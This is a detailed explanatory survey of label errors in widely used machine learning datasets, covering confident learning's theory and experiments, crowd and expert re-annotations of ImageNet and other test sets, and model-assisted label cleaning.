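In the proof, the probabilities are ideal, so the threshold for "cat" is a weighted average of the rates at which cats, dogs and other animals get the label "cat". The weights are the animals' shares among the examples with that label. By the second condition, the rate for cats is the highest of these rates, and an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it, so every cat reaches the threshold for "cat". A cat may also reach the threshold of another class, but the method then chooses the most probable of these classes, which is "cat" by the first condition.

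If no example reaches two thresholds, the first condition is unnecessary, and the method can succeed where a vote among similar examples fails. Suppose people label 10 of 100 cats "dog" and 60 of 100 dogs "cat", so most dogs have the wrong label. The ideal model returns p(cat) = 0.9 for every cat and 0.6 for every dog, so "cat" is the top class for all 200 animals. Flagging every label that differs from the top class would flag the 50 animals labelled "dog", 40 of which are dogs.

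The thresholds separate the two classes, so confident learning flags all 70 wrong labels and no others. The 90 cats and 60 dogs labeled "cat" give that label a threshold of (90 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.6) ÷ 150 = 0.78. The 10 cats and 40 dogs labeled "dog" give a threshold of (10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 50 = 0.34. Every dog counts as a dog because its p(dog) of 0.4 is above 0.34 and its p(cat) of 0.6 is below 0.78. Every cat counts as a cat because its p(cat) of 0.9 is above 0.78 and its p(dog) of 0.1 is below 0.34.

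This works only because the errors fall at random among the dogs. If the 60 mislabelled dogs were all spaniels, the model could learn that spaniels are "cats", and the method would miss those errors.

No real model returns ideal probabilities. The second theorem allows the probabilities to be wrong for every example and every class, within a limit. Apart from an average shift for each class, which also moves the threshold, the error in a probability must be no larger than the distance between its ideal value and the threshold. In the example with 200 animals, the model's p(dog) for a dog could differ from 0.4 by at most 0.06. The theorem also requires that no example reaches two thresholds and that the second condition above holds. Under these conditions, confident learning finds the label errors exactly, and its estimated table is correct up to rounding. With five examples of a class, for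 instance, the estimated error rate can be 40% but not 39%.

The theorem's condition rules out any error that would move a predicted probability across its threshold, so the method's counts cannot change. The theorem shows that confident learning doesn't need accurate probabilities, only probabilities on the right side of each threshold. Nobody can check whether a particular model's predictions meet this condition without knowing the true labels.

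### Planted errors in CIFAR-10

To test the method against known errors, Northcutt and colleagues changed the labels of 20%, 40% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They set the rate of confusion for each pair of classes at random, and in some versions up to 60% of the possible confusions never occurred. Such uneven errors are closer to those in real datasets than evenly spread ones, since people mislabel missiles as projectiles but not as wool. They trained the networks on the changed labels and tested them on images with their original labels.

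With 20% of the labels wrong, the default method's flags had 67% to 70% precision and 86% to 88% recall. At the lower end of both ranges, that means finding about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels among the 50,000 training images, and also flagging about 4,200 correct ones. With 40% wrong, precision rose to 77% to 78%, and recall was 84% to 91%.

Removing the flagged images and retraining produced much better classifiers, even though about a third of the removed images had correct labels at the lowest noise level. The table shows the range of test accuracy, in percent, across the patterns of confusion.

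| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Flags from the top class alone | Default confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78–79 | 89–90 | 91 |
| 40% | 57–61 | 83–84 | 87 |
| 70% | 27–30 | 31–39 | 32–42 |

Most of the gain came from removing labels that disagreed with held-out predictions. The thresholds added about one to three percentage points at the two lower noise levels. At 20% noise, the best of seven competing methods reached 88% to 90%. It also used held-out predictions but repeated the whole process several times. Its training took 6 to 20 hours at the two lower noise levels, compared with under three hours for confident learning.

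Every method did badly at 70% noise, where the average class kept only 30% of its correct labels. Because the errors were spread unevenly across the wrong labels, some wrong labels were probably more common than the right one.

The estimated table of error rates was also close to the real one. At 20% and 40% noise, the estimate for a cell was typically off by between 0.004 and 0.005. That is about the size of the values being estimated, since the 90 cells that hold label errors average only 0.0044 when 40% of the labels are wrong. The method can therefore measure the main confusions in a dataset better than the rare ones. In the most uneven pattern at 40% noise, six cells held more than half of the label errors, averaging over 0.03 each, and stood out clearly.

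### From planted errors to natural ones

Confident learning assumes that an example's chance of being mislabeled depends only on its true class. The experiments make this assumption true by adding errors at random within each class. Every image of a truck is equally likely to be relabeled "automobile", whether the truck is clear or unusual. People tend to mislabel the unusual ones, where the model is also least reliable. The experiments therefore show that confident learning works when its assumption holds, but they don't show how well it finds errors made by people.

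Li and colleagues ran confident learning on both kinds of error with the same modern network, already trained on ImageNet. They reported the share of labels flagged and the precision of the flags, from which recall follows:

recall = share flagged × precision ÷ share wrong.

The table gives their results in percent, with recall calculated this way.

| Dataset and source of errors | Wrong labels | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
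|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planted at random | 20.3 | 20.5 | 96 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, planted between similar classes | 20.1 | 17.4 | 77 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, one per image | 16.5 | 14.4 | 94 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, combined | 8.3 | 5.8 | 92 | 64 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3 | 34.7 | 84 | 70 |
| Food-101N, images from the web | 19.2 | 19.8 | 46 | 48 |

This network did far better on randomly planted errors than the one from 2019, whose flags were often wrong. The main reason is probably that the model is stronger, though the planted errors also followed a different pattern. Human errors on the same images were again harder to find. The recall of 64% for the combined labels is especially informative, because the errors that remain after combining are more often ones made by several annotators.

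Recall also fell to 67% when Li and colleagues planted errors between similar classes, such as labelling trucks "automobile". They changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to a single other class. The correct label was still the most common one, so the first theorem's conditions on the labels held, but the network's probabilities were evidently not good enough to separate the classes.

Li and colleagues also tested their own method, which could detect those errors. It examines the gradient of each example in a single trained model. The overall size of the gradient shrinks once the model has memorised a label, but its pattern across the network still depends on both the image and the label. The method flags a label if switching it to the nearest other class makes the pattern more typical of that class than it was of the original one. For errors between similar classes in CIFAR-10,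 its precision was 96% and its recall about 86%. Over eleven sets of noisy labels, its precision was 94%, compared with 85% for confident learning, but it found a smaller share of the errors in human labels. Its error count averaged 74% of the true number, compared with 93% for confident learning.

Confident learning can estimate a dataset's error rate accurately even when many of the labels it flags are correct. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled by search query, it flagged 19.8% of the labels, and 19.2% were actually wrong. The two figures were close because the method missed about as many errors as it raised false alarms, but more than half of the labels it flagged were correct.

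Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, compared confident learning's flags with human opinion on the original CIFAR-10 test labels, without planting any errors. About 50 people had labelled each image for an earlier project. For over 30% of the flagged images, all of these people had chosen the given label. Those flags were probably false alarms, because CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes and 50 people are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Zhang and Evans also scored each label's uncertainty by adding the share of people who rejected it to the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image scores above 0.5 if, for example, more than a quarter of the people agree on another class. However many images the method was allowed to flag, fewer than a quarter of the flagged images scored above 0.5. Few CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so even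 a small rate of false alarms lowers precision a great deal.

Measuring recall on natural errors requires reviewing every label. Larson and Leach (2026) did this in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* for a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and forms. They found that 11.8% of the labels in the 40,000-page test set were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning with eleven models, and its estimates of the error rate ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. Depending on the model, 40% to 57% of the flags were correct, and they covered only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

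The thresholds lowered recall here. Flagging every page whose top class differed from its label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the wrong labels, at a similar precision. When a model gives most pages a probability close to one, the thresholds are also close to one, and a wrong label goes unflagged unless the model gives another class a similarly high probability. This may be why the most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors.

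The models had also learned from training pages with many of the same mistakes. Across the whole collection, the reviewers found 3,253 memos labelled "letter". In the test set, nearly a third of the "letter" labels were wrong, and confident learning found about one in eight of these errors.

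## How many errors have models found in widely used test sets?

Larson and Leach reviewed all 40,000 pages of a test set to count its wrong labels. A much cheaper method is to have a model flag suspicious labels and people check only those. Northcutt and colleagues used this method in 2021 on ten widely used datasets, with about $1,600 of crowd work, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

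The ten datasets were chosen from the most cited on a Wikipedia list. Six contain images, three contain text and one contains sound clips. In several, nobody looked at each example and picked its class. QuickDraw consists of doodles from an online game that asked players to draw a given word, and that word became the label whatever the player drew. The label of a post in 20 Newsgroups is the discussion group where it appeared. A film review in IMDB is labeled positive if its author gave the film at least 7 points out of 10, and negative if the author gave it 4 or fewer.

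### Flags and confirmed errors

Every model in the study was trained on the same kind of labels it checked. For most datasets, the researchers trained a model on the training set and then on parts of the test set, so that the prediction for each test example came from a model that hadn't trained on that example. For ImageNet, they used a publicly available network trained only on the training set. QuickDraw, Caltech-256 and Amazon Reviews have no separate test set, so the researchers searched the whole dataset. They used common models, mostly standard image networks, with simpler classifiers for text.

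The researchers then used confident learning to estimate the number of errors in each dataset and flagged that many labels, starting with the most suspicious. This produced 6.8 million flags for QuickDraw and 533,000 for Amazon Reviews, so Mechanical Turk workers checked random samples of the flagged labels in those two datasets. They checked every flagged label in the other eight.

| Dataset | Examples | Flags checked | Confirmed | Precision | Confirmed without a majority | Estimated error rate |
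|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 2 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 32 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 210 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 99 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 598 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 563 | 10.12% |
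| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 43 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 552 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 430 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 90% | not reported | 1.35% |

The error rate is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples. For the two largest datasets, the researchers estimated the number of errors by multiplying the number of flagged labels by the share of sampled flags that were confirmed as errors, which gives about 5.1 million errors in QuickDraw. They call the rates lower bounds because the rates exclude wrong labels that the models did not flag. Experts who reviewed some of ImageNet's unflagged images for the study found more errors.

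On average, 51% of flags were correct, but the share varied widely between test sets. On MNIST, 85 of 100 flags were false alarms, though these made up under 1% of the images and there were few errors to find. CIFAR-100 was worse because the method flagged 22% of the test set and workers upheld the original label in about three quarters of those cases. AudioSet's 90% is hard to interpret because each clip can carry several labels and the researchers published no breakdown of the workers' answers for AudioSet.

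### How strict was the crowd check?

Five workers independently reviewed each flagged example. They saw the given label and the model's suggestion in random order, each beside sample images of that class, and could choose either label, both or neither. They took about five seconds per image. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

This rule counts doubt as error. Suppose that two workers choose the given label, two choose "both" and one chooses the model's suggestion. Four of the five then think that the given label fits, but the flag counts as confirmed. The rule can also reject correct labels when an example is hard to recognise. If each worker independently chooses a correct label with probability q, the chance that the rule rejects it is

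P(rejected) = Σ C(5, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁵⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 2.

Five workers wrongly confirm a flag on a correct label when fewer than three of them choose that label. If each worker independently has a 90% chance of choosing it, this happens 0.9% of the time. The rate rises to 5.8% if each worker's chance is 80%, and to 32% if it is 60%. Workers who clicked at random among the four answers would choose the given label a quarter of the time, and five of them would confirm 90% of all flags. Since models tend to flag difficult examples, some of the confirmed errors are probably correct labels that the workers found hard to judge.

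In 552 of IMDB's 725 confirmed errors, and in 32 of CIFAR-10's 54, no answer had a majority among the workers. A stricter count would include only cases in which a majority chose the model's suggestion or a majority chose "neither". Applied to the breakdown that Northcutt and colleagues published, this count lowers the error rate from 2.9% to 0.7% for IMDB, from 5.8% to 3.4% for ImageNet and from 0.54% to 0.22% for CIFAR-10. The average over the nine datasets with a breakdown falls from 3.5% to 2.0%. The stricter count misses some real errors, such as an image for which two workers choose the suggestion, two choose "neither" and one chooses the given label. But it also removes the 597 ImageNet images in which most workers saw both classes, where the given label was right but incomplete.

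Another problem is that the labels in the review datasets are the reviewers' own scores, so a confirmed error means that the workers read a review differently from the person who wrote it. Sometimes the text makes clear that the score is wrong. One Amazon customer gave five stars but wrote that this was "under duress" and that three would be fairer. Another, who had probably clicked on the wrong star, gave a product five stars and told people not to waste their money on it. But if a review is merely lukewarm, the reviewer's score is better evidence of their opinion than a stranger's reading is.

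The workers also saw the model's suggestion, so the check was not blind. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measured how much a suggestion can influence annotators when they choose an object's class. For kitchen items in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, annotators chose a class 16.8 percentage points more often, on average, when the form proposed it. The difference was 7.0 points for Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, and there was no such bias in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The workers in the ten-dataset study saw two labels instead of one, so the biases towards each may partly cancel out, but they would still make workers less likely to answer "neither".

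Workers mistakenly accepted the model's suggested label, "scorpion", for an ImageNet photograph labeled "tick". The animal is a camel spider, which is neither. All five workers agreed on the model's suggestion for only 468 of the 5,440 flagged ImageNet images, and Northcutt and colleagues warn that even unanimous corrections are sometimes wrong.

The sample images used to show workers what each class looks like could also pass on systematic errors, because they were chosen from the dataset by its given labels. Most images in ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class show domestic ferrets, so the samples would probably have shown them too, and a worker comparing another domestic ferret with them would have accepted the wrong label. The check is therefore better evidence about isolated mistakes than about errors that affect a whole class.

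### Correct labels that looked wrong

Some false alarms came from unusual views of ordinary objects. One was a cropped photograph that showed only part of an old sewing machine. Another, taken from a cockpit, showed a runway and just the nose of the plane. The label "airplane" is correct, but most photographs of planes show them from outside, so a model that relies on similar images has few to compare it with. Other false alarms were a badly drawn 5 and a straw used as a pole in a miniature village.

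Sarcasm caused false alarms in the Amazon reviews. The 2019 paper on confident learning by Northcutt and colleagues lists the 20 highest-ranked flags, including two one-star reviews for which the model suggested five stars. One reads, in full, "So this is what today's music has become?" The other calls an album just what the world needs. The model averaged numerical codes for each review's words and short phrases, which captures praise and complaint in the wording but not irony. Most of the other flags look right, including several enthusiastic one-star reviews whose writers may have thought that one star was the best score.

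### ImageNet's training set

The 2019 paper also includes a smaller check of ImageNet's training set. The model learned from that set's labels, but the prediction for each image came from a version that had not trained on it. Northcutt and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 500 images flagged by a method called pruning by noise rate. They found some problem with the label in 58% of them, and the rest were false alarms. The 58% includes images that show several classes and defects in the classes themselves, as well as wrong labels, so the share of strict label errors must be lower.

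The largest groups of flags came mostly from overlapping classes. The method counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs. Both labels are right in such cases, since a missile is a projectile and a bathtub is a tub. The method also counted 410 images labelled "corn" as "ear", which in ImageNet means an ear of corn, and 407 labelled "keyboard" as "space bar".

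Retraining a network without the flagged images raised its validation accuracy slightly, even with about 10% less training data. Removing the same number of random images generally gave worse results. Removing flagged images helped much more on one of the two "maillot" classes, whose images the method had often assigned to the other. The validation labels contain similar errors, so these results measure agreement with ImageNet's labels as well as real improvement.

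### Missing objects

The largest recent counts for object detection come from people who labelled the images again, and researchers then used the results to test models. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* covers four datasets. Several annotators in turn marked every object they could find with a point, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each one. The researchers counted the objects missing from the original labels in two ways. The lenient count includes any object whose class had at least 50% support. The strict count requires 80% support and a height of at least 40 pixels.

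| Dataset | Change in labelled objects | Missing, lenient count | Missing, strict count | Precision of flags | Recall of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | +60% | 22,710 | 961 | 57% | 62% |
| COCO | +40% | 16,219 | 2,685 | 38% | 51% |
| Pascal VOC | +9% | 3,654 | 761 | 37% | 54% |
| Cityscapes | +5% | 5,249 | 2,229 | 28% | 44% |

Much of the lenient count comes from different rules about what to label. KITTI's creators marked some regions as "don't care" instead of labelling everything in them, and COCO sometimes has one label for a whole group. The new annotators labelled every object they could see, however small. Wrong classes were rare by comparison. COCO had 254 such errors under the lenient count and 98 under the strict one, less than 1% of the original labels either way.

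The last two columns show how well a model would have found the errors in the lenient setting, which also counts misplaced boxes and wrong classes. The model was Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that looks for objects named in words. The researchers treated every object it found that was missing from the dataset as a possible error, and ranked these by the model's confidence. This simple ranking balanced precision and recall better than all three published methods they tried. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best balance on the known errors, whereas in practice nobody knows the errors beforehand.

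On KITTI, Grounding DINO behaved like a model that had not learned the dataset's labelling habits. With the original labels, its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and classifying objects, was 29, compared with 65 to 79 for three detectors trained on KITTI. With the new labels, under the strict agreement threshold, its score rose to 39, while the other three fell to about 27. Those three had evidently learned which objects KITTI leaves unlabelled, which makes them less useful for finding missing labels.

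*From Label Error Detection to Correction* trained two detectors on about four fifths of KITTI's labelled images, then used them to look for pedestrian label errors in the rest, which had 896 pedestrian labels. A careful re-annotation of those remaining images found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 badly placed boxes. Depending on the limits set on size and certainty, between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or misplaced label. Under one fairly strict setting there were 330 errors, of which one detector could find at most 186 and the other at most 260. Both detectors rarely found very small pedestrians because the original labels included few of them.

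The same study shows that correcting labels cheaply can do harm. The re-annotation collected about 48 answers per box, some on whether the box held a real person and the rest on what the person was doing. The cheapest alternative asked 11 people only whether the object was a pedestrian. It introduced several hundred errors, and the researchers concluded that low-quality checks add more errors than they remove. Boxes in street scenes are often tiny and blurred, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs. Still, the ten-dataset study had fewer than half as many people check each flag.

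### Segmented images

In semantic segmentation, people label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Penquitt and colleagues found 459 errors in the validation set of Cityscapes, 228 by reviewing labels flagged by an older method and 231 by reviewing labels flagged by their own network, which was trained on planted errors. Both methods compare the labels with the predictions of a model that was itself trained on Cityscapes.

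Finding these errors took a lot of reviewing. When the researchers scored their network against the full list, only 6.6% of its flags matched a listed error, whereas 40% had been right in the test with planted errors. That left about 14 unmatched flags for each match, though some may have been real errors missing from the list, which the researchers do not claim is complete. The network found 70% of the listed errors, but the list contains only errors that one of the two methods had flagged, so the share of all errors it found is unknown.

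Precision varied as much here as in the ten-dataset study. The researchers also applied their method to 200 random images from each of four other collections and kept only the high-scoring flags. Real errors accounted for 35 of 85 flags in COCO and 95 of 319 in LIVECell, a collection of cell microscopy images. The researchers could confirm only 21 of 377 in ADE20K, whose 150 classes made the review difficult.

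### Chest scans and language models

A language model can judge labels without first being trained on them, if someone gives it written definitions. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues tried this on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans with the radiologists' written reports. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which nobody had trained to reproduce CT-RATE's labels, read 24,434 reports and decide whether each of 18 abnormalities was present. A smaller text model called RadBERT had extracted the existing labels from the reports, so they were not human annotations (*CT-AGRG*, 2024).

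GPT-5.4's answers matched 96.4% of the roughly 440,000 labels. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases, excluding three in which they accepted both answers. Lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, had far more disagreements than any other abnormality, so the radiologists reviewed it separately and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases. Some of the original labels apparently counted any mention of small lymph nodes as a sign of disease. A model trained on the labels could easily have learned this systematic error. GPT-5.4 worked from the reports instead, so its answers did not depend on how often the error occurred.

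These shares describe only the disputed labels. To measure overall quality, the radiologists also labelled 100 randomly chosen reports. On a score that combines precision and recall, the original labels reached 93.8%, GPT-5.4 reached 95.1%, and a majority vote of three language models reached 96.0%. The original labels were already good on average, and the main benefit was finding a category with a serious problem.

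The radiologists reviewed the reports, not the scans. If a report omitted an enlarged lymph node, the original label, GPT-5.4's answer and the radiologists' verdict would all be wrong in the same way. Their review is a good check on whether a program read the report correctly, but it cannot show whether the patient had the disease.

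## Did expert re-annotation of ImageNet confirm the errors?

The crowd check of ImageNet covered only images that the model had flagged. Northcutt and colleagues also ran a slower review that included unflagged images. They randomly chose one unflagged validation image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. The three researchers served as the expert reviewers, with help from an experienced data labeller. They looked up unfamiliar classes online and spent an average of 67 seconds per image, including discussion, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers.

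The reviewers chose from the same four answers as the crowd. For an unflagged image, the model's suggestion was its most probable class other than the given label. Nobody told the reviewers which images the model had flagged. At least two of them judged each image separately, and their answers matched on 77% of images. The reviewers then discussed the other 438 until they settled on one answer for each. The 77% agreement is modest, because the given label was the final answer for 72% of images, and two people answering at random in the same proportions as the final answers would match on about 54%.

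### Most of the errors had no flag

| Reviewers' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Given label | 548 | 840 |
| Model's suggestion instead | 165 | 32 |
| Both | 122 | 91 |
| Neither | 99 | 37 |
| Total | 934 | 1,000 |

The reviewers found a problem with the label in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones, so a flag did carry information. But the model had flagged only 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, about 11%. Scaled up to the whole set, the review implies

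problems with a flag = 5,440 × 386/934 ≈ 2,250,

problems without a flag = 44,560 × 160/1,000 ≈ 7,130,

recall = 2,250 ÷ (2,250 + 7,130) ≈ 24%.

Confident learning caught about a quarter of the problems. Northcutt and colleagues added the problems it missed, about 14% of all images, to the 6% that crowd workers had confirmed, and concluded that closer to 20% of the validation labels are wrong.

That figure is too high if only wrong labels count as errors. For 91 of the 160 unflagged images with a problem, the reviewers answered "both", meaning the given label was right but incomplete. The table shows the same calculation under three definitions of an error, all using the experts' verdicts.

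| What counts as an error | Precision of flags | Recall of flags | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer except the given label | 41% | 24% | 18.8% |
| The suggestion instead, or neither | 28% | 33% | 9.2% |
| The suggestion instead | 18% | 40% | 4.8% |

The middle row is the closest to a count of wrong labels, at about 9%. The flags were better at finding some problems than others. Images whose label the reviewers replaced with the model's suggestion were 5.5 times as common among flagged images as among unflagged ones. For images that showed both classes, the ratio was only 1.4. This makes sense because a model can give a high probability to a label that is right but incomplete.

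These estimates come from a fairly small sample, so chance alone could put the 9% anywhere between about 8% and 11%. The sample also took one flagged image per class, which gives too little weight to classes with many flags. The crowd had rejected 49% of the sampled labels but 54% of all flagged labels, so the sampled flags were probably a little less accurate than average. Raising their precision in proportion would only increase the recall from 24% to 26%.

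The experts rejected 386 of the 934 flagged labels, while the crowd had rejected 453. The published comparison gives nearly equal rates, 41% for the experts and 42% for the crowd, because it leaves out 103 images on which the crowd reached no majority. The crowd's total of 2,916 errors includes those images. If the crowd overcounted at the same rate throughout that total, the experts would have confirmed about 2,480 of them. The crowd also preferred the model's suggestion more often than the experts did (205 images against 165) and answered "neither" less often (53 against 99).

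### Choosing among several candidates

A year earlier, *Are we done with ImageNet?* had presented new labels for the validation set, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"). ImageNet's workers had judged each label on its own, but a label that looks plausible alone can look wrong beside the alternatives. For example, an image labeled "quill" showed a feather boa, and one labeled "passenger car" showed a school bus. The researchers wanted raters to compare candidate labels side by side, but 1,000 classes were too many to compare at once, so they used models to draw up a shortlist.

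To choose the models, the researchers first asked five computer vision experts to label 256 images. They then searched 19 models for a combination whose proposals covered at least 97% of the experts' labels with as few extra labels as possible. They chose six models, which together proposed an average of 7.4 classes per image. If all six agreed with ImageNet's label, the researchers kept it without asking human raters. This settled 25,111 images. For each of the other 24,889, five crowd raters said whether each candidate class was present, seeing up to eight candidates at a time. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate how often each rater made mistakes and weighted the answers accordingly.

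The process produced at least one label for 46,837 images and none for the remaining 3,163. Where there were new labels, ImageNet's own label was among them 90.0% of the time. The share of given labels that ReaL does not support is therefore

(0.10 × 46,837 + 3,163) ÷ 50,000 ≈ 15.7%.

This probably overstates the number of wrong labels, since raters were told to answer yes only if they were 95% certain and may have rejected every candidate because they were unsure. A simple majority vote of the same raters missed 28% of the labels the experts had accepted, so the researchers used the statistical method instead.

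By 2022, the best models disagreed with ImageNet's labels so rarely that people could review every case. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a model with three billion parameters on 20,000 validation images for which an earlier expert panel had approved additional labels. The model's answer matched none of the approved labels for 676 images. A panel of five reviewed all 676, discussed every new prediction on which they disagreed, and decided by majority. The discussion changed some outcomes because one panellist had noticed evidence that the others had overlooked.

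For 221 of the 676 images, the model had given an answer that no earlier model had proposed. For 140 of these, the panel either accepted the answer or rejected the existing label. The panel then reviewed the remaining 536 images, including some that an earlier panel had ruled on, and removed another 158 from the list of mistakes. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes. In one photograph of an unbaked bagel, the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel", which is a fair description. In another, the "bee" was a bee-fly, a kind of fly.

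Vasudevan and colleagues say that 44% of the model's mistakes were in fact correct, but that figure also includes images that the panel found unclear or whose label it considered faulty. The panel could also see the model's predicted class and confidence, so the review was less blind than the one from 2021. Even so, the panel classed 41% of the 378 remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

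### Asking people who know the animals

None of these reviews required knowledge of animals, though animals make up a large part of ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* found its new labels no better than the originals for classes that only specialists can tell apart. For images with an animal label, its statistical method counted ImageNet's label as a sixth rater, because the original labels drew indirectly on expert websites. The new animal labels were therefore partly based on the old ones.

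For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals. The ecologists found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall, and over 90% were wrong in some classes. If the errors were random slips of attention, a class of 50 images would contain about six, and a class with more than 45 would almost never occur. Most of the errors in the worst classes must therefore have a shared cause, such as a search term that returned the wrong species.

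The wildlife expert who found that the "black-footed ferret" class mostly shows domestic ferrets also relabelled the "mink", "weasel" and "polecat" classes. Results in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) imply that the label was right for 34 of the 50 "mink" images, 22 of the 50 "weasel" images and 16 of the 50 "polecat" images. Only one "black-footed ferret" label was right, so the four classes have 73 correct labels out of 200. Renaming the ferret class "domestic ferret" would raise the total to 112, leaving 44% of the labels wrong.

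Much of this comes from the names. In American English, "weasel" can mean the whole family of animals, including minks, polecats and ferrets, and "polecat" can mean a skunk. The European polecat is also the ancestor of the domestic ferret, and the two can interbreed. A crowd worker with a dictionary definition had little chance of telling them apart. Even specialists often rely on the surroundings in the photograph, so some of the expert's labels may be wrong. But the expert was unlikely to think that "ferret" and "black-footed ferret" meant the same thing, so this relabelling is close to an independent check of the most common error in the class.

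According to Vasudevan and colleagues, specialists from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology had earlier estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images are labeled with the wrong species.

### Labelling every image from scratch

For their re-annotation, called ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues reversed ImageNet's original procedure, which started from class definitions. Before labeling individual images, the annotators studied all the validation images in a class, wrote down what the images showed, and revised the class's name or definition if necessary. They worked through related classes together, in 97 groups with a median of seven classes, so they would be more likely to notice images of one class in another.

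The seven annotators were aged 16 to 50, and the researchers trained them on classes chosen for their difficulty. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, then compared their answers. For plants and animals, the annotators consulted iNaturalist, a website with photographs identified by experts. They drew a box around every object that stood out and could give it more than one label.

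Their labels allow a more detailed breakdown of the 12% of validation images whose given label is wrong:

| What the image shows | Images | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, different from the given label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several ImageNet classes, none of them the given label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |
| Total | 6,036 | 12.1% |

Another 15,279 images show the labelled class together with at least one other class. With the 1,387 images in the table's second row, they make up the 33.3% of the validation set that has more than one valid label.

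The 12.1% total is fairly close to the 9% implied by the 2021 expert review, which used different reviewers and a different interface. Some of the difference may come from definitions. The 2021 experts had one suggested class beside the given label, and could answer "both" or "given label" for an object that the later annotators, using revised definitions, would have assigned to another class.

The new definitions also hide some errors. When the images in a class consistently showed something other than its name, Volkov and colleagues preferred to change the name and keep the images. Their definitions therefore describe what ImageNet contains, even where that differs from what the organisers meant to collect. Under the original definitions, each such class would add as many as 50 wrong labels, raising the error rate by up to 0.1 percentage points. A mistake in the shared list of definitions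 also affects every image in the class.

Volkov and colleagues name other weaknesses. All the annotators had a European background, which may have affected how they labelled unfamiliar objects such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. The annotators were also not wildlife experts, so the ecologists' review remains the better evidence for many species. A second round of verification was still under way when the results came out in August 2026, though the team expected only minor changes.

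### Images that every classifier gets wrong

People who build benchmarks often try to make a harder test by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) uses the two complete sets of new labels, ReImageNet and ReaL, to check how many of the labels in such a selection are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet missed, 61% of the labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 69% according to ReaL. Over all images, the figures are 11.1% and 15.7%, leaving out images on which a ReImageNet annotator was unsure. Wrong labels are therefore much more common among the missed images, whichever team did the relabelling.

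Very few of these images are hard in the intended sense. Only 41 of the 1,892 are correctly labelled pictures of a single object according to both sets of labels. For 71% of the images, at least one of the 66 classifiers predicted a class that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. The classifiers also failed consistently, returning the given label only 0.7% of the time when the researcher cropped the images in eight new random ways.

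The share of wrong labels grows as the selection becomes stricter:

share wrong among kept images = share wrong overall × (share of wrong labels kept ÷ share of all images kept).

The fraction in brackets rises because, as classifiers are added, correctly labelled images drop out of the set that all of them miss faster than wrongly labelled ones do. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.34. A single standard network missed 23.5% of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers missed about 3.75%, which is 2.65 halvings from 23.5%. The expected share of wrong labels is therefore 28% × 1.34^2.65 ≈ 61%, which matches the observed share.

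A curve fitted to these classifiers also predicted the results for two other groups of models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. One group consisted of 22 models that match pictures to written class names without needing ImageNet's training labels. The concentration of wrong labels is therefore not limited to networks that learned from ImageNet. It was even stronger on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images that other researchers collected by imitating ImageNet's procedure. People had relabelled that set separately, and according to their labels, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had been mislabelled, compared with 11.9% overall.

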